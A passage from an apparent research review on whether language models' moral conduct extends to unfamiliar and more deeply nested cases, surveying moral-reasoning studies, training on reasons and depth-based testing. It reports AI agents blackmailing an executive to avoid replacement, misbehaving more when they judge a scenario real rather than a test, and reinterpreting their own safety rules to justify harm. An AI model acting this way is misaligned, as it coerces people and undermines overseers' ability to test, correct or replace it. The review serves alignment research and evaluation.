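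One study trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a moral task with between 1,000 and 210,000 examples and, for comparison, on telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on new film reviews kept rising with more data and approached 100%. On the moral task, more data did not improve accuracy on new situations in one dataset and barely improved it in the other. When the input was a moral rule of thumb instead of a situation, the model soon got nearly all of its training examples right but still did clearly worse on new ones, so the difficulty was not in fitting the training data.

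Next they fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to produce moral judgments and rules of thumb. For each test case, they drew a random sample of training cases and split it in half by how similar the model's representations of those cases were to its representation of the test case. The model assigned a higher probability to the more similar half's answers, as answers to the test case, in between 91% and 99.8% of test cases, depending on the model and task.

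They conclude that the models generalize only where they have learned from closely similar cases. The experiment does not quite establish this. Similar situations usually deserve similar verdicts, so a model that followed the correct moral rule would also tend to give a new case the verdict of its nearest neighbours. The two explanations predict different verdicts for cases that look alike but differ in one decisive fact, and for cases like the birthday party and the marijuana, which look different but share a principle.

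The flat accuracy curve is better evidence, but it could also arise because people disagree about which concern a situation involves, in which case no amount of data would bring a model to 100%. The models are also small and old. Still, one result suggests that they could use more than resemblance. Training the models to name the moral concern before giving a judgment roughly doubled the word overlap between Mistral's judgments and the reference answers in one dataset, and more than quadrupled it in the other. Later experiments trained models on full explanations.

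### The same kind of reasoning for six dilemmas

Larger and newer models produce fluent moral arguments about almost anything. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested whether those arguments depend on the case at hand. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models, using three styles of prompt and six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife.

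Other language models then sorted the answers into the stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In this theory, people reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, from social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles at stages 5 and 6.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
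| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, where 1 would be perfect consistency, and call this consistency across dilemmas nearly robotic. They suggest that alignment fine-tuning has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without doing the reasoning, which they call moral ventriloquism.

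They also compared the stage of each argument with the stage that the chosen action seemed to express. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reasons and choices mostly went together, though in some models they often did not. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, whose arguments used the language of universal principles to support rule-following or conventional choices. They were smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

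The mismatch is a reason to distrust a model's explanation as a guide to the rule behind its choices. The claim about uniformity is weaker. A stage is a coarse label, and two arguments that both appeal to principles can cite different principles and facts. The statistic also may not measure what the text suggests. The paper's appendix describes an intraclass correlation that treats models as the subjects and dilemmas as the raters. Here a high value means that models that score high on one dilemma also score high on the others, and it would stay high even if every model dropped a whole stage on the same dilemma.

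Another difficulty, which Kasat and colleagues raise themselves, is that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble the answers that alignment fine-tuning rewards, so the scale may simply detect that training. The six dilemmas are also familiar. Textbooks and websites have discussed the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma for decades, so the models' training data almost certainly includes many sample answers to both.

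### Could uniform answers reflect a stable principle?

Giving the same answer in every case counts against a model only if the cases call for different answers. A network that has learned NESTED gives the same answer to every string in Li and colleagues' out-of-distribution test, and is always right. Similarly, a model that appeals to human dignity in six dilemmas may be applying one principle to six cases in which dignity matters.

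A better test changes one fact at a time. A model that follows a principle should change its answer when a fact relevant to the principle changes, and keep the same answer when anything else changes. Several studies have run similar tests, with mixed results.

Models respond to some facts that most people consider relevant. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated 400 test items from diagrams of cause and effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged an action less permissible when the harm was a necessary means to the good outcome than when it was a side effect. They also judged it less permissible when the harm was avoidable than when it would have happened anyway. Human participants showed both patterns.

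In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into those about outcomes, such as saving more lives, and those about duties and fairness, such as treating everyone equally. Every model gave more reasons about outcomes when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

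One stable rule would produce this pattern, though at first it looks like switching between moral theories: save the larger group, and if the groups are the same size, treat everyone as equals. When the choice is between two individuals, the number of lives can't be a reason to choose either one. So far the reply about stable principles holds up well.

It accounts less well for another of their results. Models relied more on duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more on outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. Asking for the reasons before or after the choice changes nothing about the people in front of the car, so at least one set of reasons does not reflect what drove the choice.

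Conversation can change the verdicts that models give. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions for ten rounds, then asked the original question again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. The actions the models would take shifted in about 40% of cases for both. In a related experiment with one-sided persuasion, stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

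Changing one's mind after hearing an argument can show good judgment, and the shift rates do not separate good arguments from bad ones. But the safety questions came from a collection of attempts to talk models into harmful answers, where a firm principle should have held. A stable principle may explain some of the uniformity that Kasat and colleagues found, particularly in short exchanges about well-known cases. It does not explain why the models' reasons depend on the order of the questions, or why their safety positions change under debate.

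### Rewarding good arguments

Developers could try to train for stability directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoped that a model which learned to argue well would also judge well. They collected dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and checked each one with a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. With P for the facts of the case and D₁ and D₂ for the two duties, the solver had to confirm that

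P and D₁ can hold together,

P and D₂ can hold together, and

P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

This rules out an easy compromise that satisfies both duties. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers combined each with each of five ethical theories, which gave 780 training prompts. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The training rewarded the arguments that won.

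| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It still sided with the narrator in nearly half of the disputes, even though it had also been given the other side's account of the same dispute. It also became slightly worse at the fables, the only one of these tests with an agreed right answer.

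The model learned a tone more clearly than anything else. It used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, wrote shorter sentences, and gave fewer reasons with "because". These changes appeared under all five ethical theories. Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. The reward directly favoured this tone, so the training had paired good arguments with a surface pattern, and the model learned the pattern.

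Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt cut the flips to 2.1% without any training, though the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Consistency under reordering is therefore easy to produce by itself, and a high score on it is weak evidence of a stable moral principle.

The solver can confirm that a dilemma is a real conflict, but it can't determine which duty should take priority. The encoding treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. The model therefore had to judge its own arguments with no correct answers to compare them against. The study also tested only one small model, with one training run per setting. A larger model or an independent judge might have done better.

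### Raising the complexity step by step

None of these experiments measures depth. To do that, researchers would need to test a model on moral cases that become more complex one step at a time, and they would need to know the maximum complexity of the cases in its training data. No published study appears to have done this. The second requirement is harder to meet, because pretraining data include novels, court judgments and family quarrels whose moral depth nobody has measured.

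The nearest attempt is an old one. *Delphi*, a model from 2021, learned to give short verdicts on everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) lists examples in which an added detail reverses the verdict:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Mowing the lawn during the daytime | expected |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | rude |
| The same, if you live in the middle of nowhere | okay |

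The last case has depth 2 on the measure used for the hospital's policy. The researchers also trained a version on simple situations only, and it did worse than a version trained on a smaller sample that mixed simple and complex ones. This fits the bracket results, where training on deeper examples extended the range networks could handle. But comparing two training sets can't show at what depth the simple-only version began to fail, or whether it failed because of depth or because the complex sentences were unfamiliar.

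In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) made dilemmas more complex in steps, but did not know how complex the models' training data was. They used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas of five steps each. In one, a person in need of money finds a wallet. A stranger then claims the wallet but seems not to recognize it, and finally pulls out a knife. At each step the model chooses between two actions, with its earlier choices still in view. Three language models had labelled each action with the value it served.

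Wu and colleagues scored each value from −0.5, if a model never chose it when it was on offer, to +0.5, if the model always did. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 at every step for all nine models. Fairness varied more, rising from +0.026 to +0.182 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper reports that no model changed from favouring a value to avoiding it, but by its own figures Claude 3.5 Haiku did, as its score for sanctity fell from +0.02 to −0.083.

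The steady preference for care is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about depth. The stakes rise with the complexity, so a change of preference may be a sensible response to the knife. Most of the added conflicts are also parallel rather than nested. Without right answers, nobody can tell whether a model that still favoured care at step five was applying a principle correctly or failing to account for the changed situation.

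In a more controlled experiment for *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better. They first described each person by one act and used the answers to give 229 acts Elo ratings, which rank chess players by wins and losses. They then described each person by two acts and rated 160 of these combinations in the same way.

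If the models simply added up a person's acts, their ratings of two separate acts would predict their rating of the two combined. The separate ratings predicted the combined one fairly well, explaining 73% of the variance, but the models systematically departed from addition. They rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, even when the sums were nearly equal. The average advantage was 35 points, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 55% of direct comparisons, and it appeared in all ten models. On five such comparisons, 25 human participants were divided, while the models' ratings all favoured the same person.

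The two acts are parallel, like "()()", so the experiment varies how much a model has to combine but keeps the depth at one level. It also has no correct answers to compare the models' judgments against, and giving extra weight to extreme acts may be reasonable, since psychologists have found that people do it too. Still, a tester who knew only how the models rated single acts would have mispredicted some of their judgments of two acts together.

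## Does teaching the reasons for a rule extend it to new situations?

A doctor who knows why the hospital makes exceptions to confidentiality can handle an exception that nobody wrote down. Developers have started to train language models in a similar way, giving them reasons for good conduct as well as examples of it. To see whether this helps in unfamiliar situations, they have mostly used a test in which the model works as an agent and can protect itself by harming someone.

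### An email agent facing replacement

The test, which Anthropic published in 2025, measures agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of its goals without being asked to. The model plays Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's emails and can send its own without approval. In the best-known version, Alex's goal is to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company now prefers a global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a system that shares that outlook. Alex also learns that Kyle is having an affair.

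The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the model's only way to stay in operation. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. The researchers saw no blackmail in control runs with neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal.

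This is harder than typical chat training, in which the model learns to decline users' harmful requests. Here the context is long, the model has tools, and behaving well means giving something up.

The situation is also artificial, and models may notice. When Anthropic told Claude to decide first whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. A low score can therefore mean that a model recognized the test. At least the two Claude models in the experiments below cannot have read about this test, because Anthropic pretrained them before publishing it.

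### The same choices, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of dilemmas, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model avoided the harmful option. Training on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%, although the dilemmas closely resembled the test scenarios.

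The researchers then collected new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. They again kept only responses that resisted the temptation, but more of these discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the gap.

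The published examples suggest that the two sets differ in more than the reasons they give. In the example produced without the extra instructions, an agent that assesses damaged fishing boats writes mostly about boat safety and rejects sabotage in one sentence. In the example produced with them, an agent under pressure to alter performance data lists the obligations it would break, then plans to record the problem and object through the proper channels. If these examples are typical, a model trained on the second set learns both why falsifying data is wrong and what to do instead.

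The most efficient training data were conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, with no temptation for the model itself. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The model bases its answer on the reason for the approval rule, which is that an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. It suggests that software could take easily reversed measures at once while people approve anything larger. Training on 85 million tokens of reasoned responses to test-like dilemmas had reduced the misalignment rate to about 1%, and three million tokens of this advice reduced it as much.

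Revising the advice before training made a large difference. After drafting each answer, Claude reread it beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so it isn't enough for training data to contain moral reasoning of some kind. The rewriting may have improved the reasons or corrected the conclusions, and the experiment does not separate the two.

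### Close to the test and far from it

Training on dilemmas like those in the test can produce a good test score without much wider improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also scored their models on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not improve results on this assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

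This makes perfect scores hard to interpret. According to a shorter account by Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the test. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations, though the later models' scores are stronger evidence.

Another experiment improved results without adding any reasons. The researchers used reinforcement learning on chats in which users make harmful requests. In some of these chats, they kept the user's request the same but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and longer and more varied instructions at the start. Scores on the agentic tests then improved faster during training, and the difference was small but statistically significant. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, the improvement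 can't be attributed to the tools alone. Still, a model trained to refuse only in chats without tools may treat a chat with tools as a different kind of situation.

### Two values from the same cheese

The transcripts in which a model prefers cream cheese to Brie come from an experiment by Li and colleagues on model spec midtraining. This method adds a stage before the usual training on examples of good conduct. In this stage, the model trains on documents, such as invented reports and articles, that discuss the developer's specification and explain how the model should behave and why.

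Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability explanation then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these preferences more weakly.

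The conversations were the same, so the documents must have determined which value each model took from those conversations. The stated explanation had an effect similar to that of the other training strings in the bracket experiments, where researchers changed those strings to change which rule a network learned. But the documents name the value outright, so the result shows that a model can apply a value it has read about to new subjects, not that it would work out the right value for itself.

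For the email test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each later example was one message and one reply. The baseline used similar conversations with a chain of thought, but no documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
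|---|---|---|
| Before either | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned behaviour. The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B, but most of the improvement for Qwen3-32B came from the conversations alone. The order of training also differed from that in the cheese experiment. In an online discussion of the work, Li and colleagues explain that they started the email test with models that had already had chat training because they wanted to know whether the method could improve finished products.

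The advantage of training on the documents shrank as the number of example conversations grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do equally well. But with enough conversations containing a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B approached zero misalignment with or without the documents.

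That convergence shows that a model can learn reasons from worked examples instead of documents, at least well enough for this test. It does not show that examples can replace reasons, because the chains of thought in those examples contain reasons too. With results near zero, any differences between the methods no longer show up on this test, though they might on a harder one. The scaling results also come from a single training run per setting.

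### Rules, reasons and more rules

A developer who wants a specification to cover more situations could explain its rules or add more rules. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote a specification with five rules, a second that added the reasons for each rule, and a third that expanded each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three had the same amount of training data.

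Both additions reduced misalignment in the email test. The clearest difference between them was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| With subrules | 12% | 2% |
| With reasons | 2% | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that a rule's purpose limits how people can read it. "Do not leak confidential information" leaves room to argue about what counts as confidential. A model that also knows whom the rule protects is less able to argue that a leak is allowed. For Qwen3-32B, though, the difference between reasons and subrules is only two percentage points.

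A later comparison found little benefit from teaching reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the same five rules. The first copy was given no reason for the rules, the second was taught to follow them because its constitution assigns them, and the third was taught a value behind them. When asked to explain their choices, the second cited its constitution and the third cited its value, so both had learned the reasons they were taught. But all three behaved similarly on tests of honesty and misalignment, both before and after further training that rewarded breaking a rule.

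The value in that study was loyalty to America. The constitution tells the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. This is a reason to follow the rule, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with harming people, and it would stop applying wherever harm served American interests. Li and colleagues' specification gave reasons that were about the conduct itself. Both results could therefore be right if the effect of teaching a reason depends on how well it fits the rule. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one copy of the model per constitution, so they could have missed small differences.

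Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons more weight in their 2026 specifications. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's new constitution describes clear rules as predictable but says they "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. The constitution still keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

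### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Models can also learn from documents that show what other AI systems do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training data millions of invented articles, lectures and stories about AI systems in difficult situations. One model's documents showed the AI always choosing well, and another's showed it always choosing badly. Each document explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

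Tice and colleagues tested the models with questions offering one good and one bad action. The model trained with the good examples picked the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without added documents. For each of these questions, the training data contained about 2,800 documents about a similar scenario. On textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit remained after later chat training.

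OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, one on the same amount of bad examples, and one on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though with smaller gaps, and the gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. In seven conversational tests, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples mostly did about equally well, though the copy with bad examples did better on one. Both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests, which included checks for hiding broken rules and cheating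 on impossible coding tasks.

OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct of either kind may simply make the subject more salient, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after chat training, their model given the bad examples behaved better than the one given no added documents.

### Comparing the designs

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
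|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anthropic's constitution, stories about AIs that follow it | a specification about self-preservation | stories and articles about AIs choosing well or badly |
| Next stage | general chats, some with examples of good conduct | conversations that follow the specification | reasoning training without safety examples |
| Blackmail or email test | 65% to 19% | 68% to 5%, 54% to 7% | better with good examples |

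OpenAI's result appears to contradict the other two. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI used about as much as Kutasov and colleagues did in their largest experiments with documents. OpenAI's documents also gave reasons for each choice.

A more important difference is the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combined result for both models. OpenAI deliberately left out the examples of good conduct to isolate the effect of the documents, so it tested roughly half of the method. It also followed the documents with a lot of training on unrelated subjects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a small model compassion for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following.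 Kutasov and colleagues' improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness and so encouraged similar behaviour.

The results also agree where the tests overlap. One of OpenAI's seven conversation tests was a version of the blackmail scenario, and the copy with good examples did better on it than both of the others. How widely such training helps is still in dispute. Kutasov and colleagues found improvements on their broader assessment, while OpenAI found no consistent benefit outside the questions closest to the documents.

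In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions within one design. Their models assign trading runs to ships' crews in an invented world, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, much as the cheese experiment would predict. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheaper crew won, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

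In conversation, that model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. The reversal makes sense, because only the 164 examples showed which motive should win. According to Marty and colleagues' compression account, even a small share of such examples can outweigh a preference between rules. But real training data contain mistakes, and rewards sometimes favour the wrong behaviour, so a reason taught in documents may not last if a few later examples contradict it.

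Google DeepMind's interpretability team got more encouraging results when it tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash in an informal study. Fine-tuning on advice-like conversations improved results on four unfamiliar tests, including a version of the email test. Training on documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. Document training was also difficult to get right, and the team's early models could list the traits described in the documents before they reliably showed them in conversation.

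### A principle, wider coverage or a different character

The models may have learned a principle, such as that a worthwhile goal does not justify coercing people. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data are the best evidence for this, because a model that had only learned how advice usually sounds would have no obvious reason to behave better when it controls an email account. The model's written reasoning in the test changed too. By default, models that blackmailed often called the act an ethical grey area and went ahead on the grounds that replacement would end their mission. In one response after the advice training, the model considered five options, judged the replacement a legitimate decision by the company, and accepted it. Yet the studies of moral dilemmas found that models' stated reasons do not always drive their choices, so this change in reasoning does not prove that the model's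 motives improved.

Wider coverage could produce many of the same results. The unused tools made training more varied without adding any principle, and on some measures subrules reduced misalignment as much as reasons did. The most direct evidence comes from Baines and colleagues, whose documents covered all seven clauses of a charter while their fine-tuning examples involved only five. The larger of two models followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy not trained on the documents. For the smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them, so some of the apparent understanding may come from examples in the documents.

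The advice data were also closer to the test than they look. Claude chose relevant principles and scenarios after receiving a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests. Li and colleagues' specification was likewise about self-preservation. Both kinds of training differed greatly from the email test in form but had a similar moral subject. Coverage still does not easily explain why 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that matched the test in form and subject.

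Another possibility is that training changed the model's idea of its own character. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, even though the stories had nothing to do with it. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI kept calm or set boundaries. Training on a few traits might then bring out a whole character that the model already associates with them. This would also fit the finding that training on one value affects others in ways their definitions don't predict.

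Research on bad behaviour offers some support. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of misconduct can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a small part of a model's internal activity throughout such training. That part was linked to a persona the model already had. With it blocked, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The paper notes that a general improvement in alignment would produce the same result. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about good conduct, because it tested how bad conduct spreads.

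If rules extend to new situations mainly through the model's character, it matters whether the model takes that character to be its own. OpenAI's documents were about AI systems in general, while many of Anthropic's were about Claude. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

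These explanations are compatible, and the main experiments test them together. For example, a document about why Claude would refuse to blackmail someone states a principle, adds a case and describes a character. Khursheed and colleagues came closest to isolating the reasons. They kept the rules the same, changed only the motive, and found little effect. A fairer test would use reasons that explain the rules better, and several training runs for each version.

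Surface habits can spread along with the values. In an early attempt to teach good judgment about when to act, the Google DeepMind team used examples in which the model sensibly asked for clarification. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### New situations and deeper ones

None of these studies measures nesting depth. The email test is long and unfamiliar, but its moral structure is simple because blackmailing Kyle is wrong and no exception in the story makes it right. It has depth 0 by the measure used for the hospital's policy. A model that followed "do not blackmail people" and ignored every exception would get a perfect score.

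The advice data may even be deeper than the email test. In the power-grid conversation, whether to relax the approval rule depends on whether the company has fixed the fault behind the earlier blackout, and the right limit may differ during a heat wave. If much of the training data looks like this, the email test is no deeper than the training data, and good results on it show that behaviour learned in conversation can carry over to an agent with tools. They don't show what the agent would do if an exception had its own exception.

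Baines and colleagues' charter would be convenient for testing this. When several crews qualify for a run, it goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. The charter breaks ties by longest wait, then by most recorded deferrals, and finally by lowest registry rank. A researcher could train a model on cases that the first two comparisons settle, then test it on cases that need the third or fourth, keeping the number of crews and the amount of text the same.

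The three explanations lead to different predictions about deeper cases. A model that had learned the purpose of the hospital's policy could apply it at any depth where it could still work out the facts. A model that had only seen more kinds of cases would be reliable up to about the depth of those cases. A model that had learned to see itself as kinder would try to protect both the patient and the partner, but might still lose track of whether the clinic had cancelled the appointment.

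## How can behaviour be tested beyond the complexity of its training?

To find out whether a system's good behaviour has a depth limit, a tester needs cases deeper than those in its training. Random sampling may supply very few of them. Four pairs of round brackets can form 14 balanced strings, and 13 of those have depth 3 or less. The counter that sticks at 3 gets all 13 right and fails only on "(((())))", so ten random tests with strings of this length would miss the fault nearly half the time. Longer strings tend to be deeper, which improves the odds:

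| Bracket pairs | Balanced strings | Depth 3 or less | Share that expose the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 7% |
| 6 | 132 | 89 | 33% |
| 10 | 16,796 | 4,181 | 75% |
| 20 | 6,564,120,420 | 63,245,986 | 99% |

With ten pairs, a few random strings would expose this counter. But a counter that sticks at 7 fails on only 151 of the 16,796 strings, and 100 random tests would miss it about 40% of the time. Random tests seldom go deep enough, since four in five of the strings have a depth of 3, 4 or 5. A tester who chooses a string of depth 8 needs only one test to find the fault.

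These figures overstate how well ordinary testing works, because they assume that every balanced string is equally likely. In practice, developers often test on examples held back from the training data. If the training strings stop at depth 3, the held-back ones do too, and even a million tests won't reveal the fault.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of some kind of case. The probability that it passes n independent tests of that kind is

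(1 − p)^n,

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose 1 in 10,000 everyday cases is too deep for the system, and it gets every one of those wrong. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, well within the bound, and a sample of 3,000 everyday cases has a 74% chance of containing no deep cases. To show that the failure rate on deep cases is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 30 million everyday cases, or 3,000 deep cases sampled directly.

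The tests also have to be independent. A model may pass all 300 rewordings of one dilemma or fail them all, and the tester then learns little more than from a single test.

Everyday samples are still useful for measuring how often a system will go wrong in its present work. OpenAI recommends that safety tests for long-running models match the distribution and length of tasks in real deployment. This is good advice for estimating the average failure rate, but such tests leave rare deep cases almost untested.

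### Raising the depth one level at a time

A tester can avoid this problem by sampling each depth separately:

1. Choose a measure of depth and write down how to count it.
2. Train the system on cases up to a known depth, with every depth up to that limit equally common.
3. Give all test cases the same length, topic and format, whatever their depth.
4. Start within the training depth and go up one level at a time until the system clearly fails.
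5. At each depth, include cases on which the rule and the likely heuristics give different answers.
6. Repeat the test with more reasoning steps.

The second step requires equal numbers because Wei's network, which saw few nested expressions, failed at a depth its training data included. Training several copies is also worthwhile because the random seed can change which rule a network learns. The test cases must stay out of training, since training on dilemmas similar to those in a test can raise the score without improving behaviour much elsewhere.

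Zhang and colleagues came close to this design with their nested plans. They drew training depths evenly from 1 up to a maximum and tested far beyond it, up to depth 40 for networks trained to depth 8. They estimated each network's limit on one set of plans and measured its performance beyond that limit on another, so a lucky estimate could not be confirmed by the same plans that produced it.

Keeping everything else the same is hard. Padding a shallow case with irrelevant text can move the important part to a different place in the input. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of position alone by adding 256 to every token's position number without changing the text. Twelve older models that learn a separate label for each position lost between 13 and 52 percentage points of accuracy. At full numerical precision, the accuracy of 21 models whose attention depends on the distance between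 tokens hardly changed. The software around a model can also affect its score. Qwen3-8B solved 1.7% of a set of programming problems in one agent program and 6.4% of the same set in another.

If a system passes all 300 independent cases at a given depth, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate at that depth is below about 1%, or 3/n for n cases. To be 95% confident in the bounds at six depths all at once, the tester has to use 4.8/n, which raises each bound to 1.6%.

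### Testing the hospital's policy

The hospital's confidentiality policy, with its five nested exceptions, could serve as a moral version of this test. A researcher could fine-tune an open-weight model on cases of depth 0, 1 and 2, then test it up to depth 5. Every case would contain five facts, but the number that affect the verdict would equal the case's depth. At depth 2, for example, three of the five would be irrelevant details such as the patient's job.

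The table compares the policy with two heuristics. One applies only the first two exceptions. The other uses only the last fact that any exception mentions, so a cancelled appointment always leads to "disclose".

| Facts | Depth | Policy | First two exceptions | Last fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The infection is dangerous and the partner knows about it | 2 | keep | keep | keep |
| The same, but the partner wrongly believes it is cured | 3 | disclose | keep | disclose |
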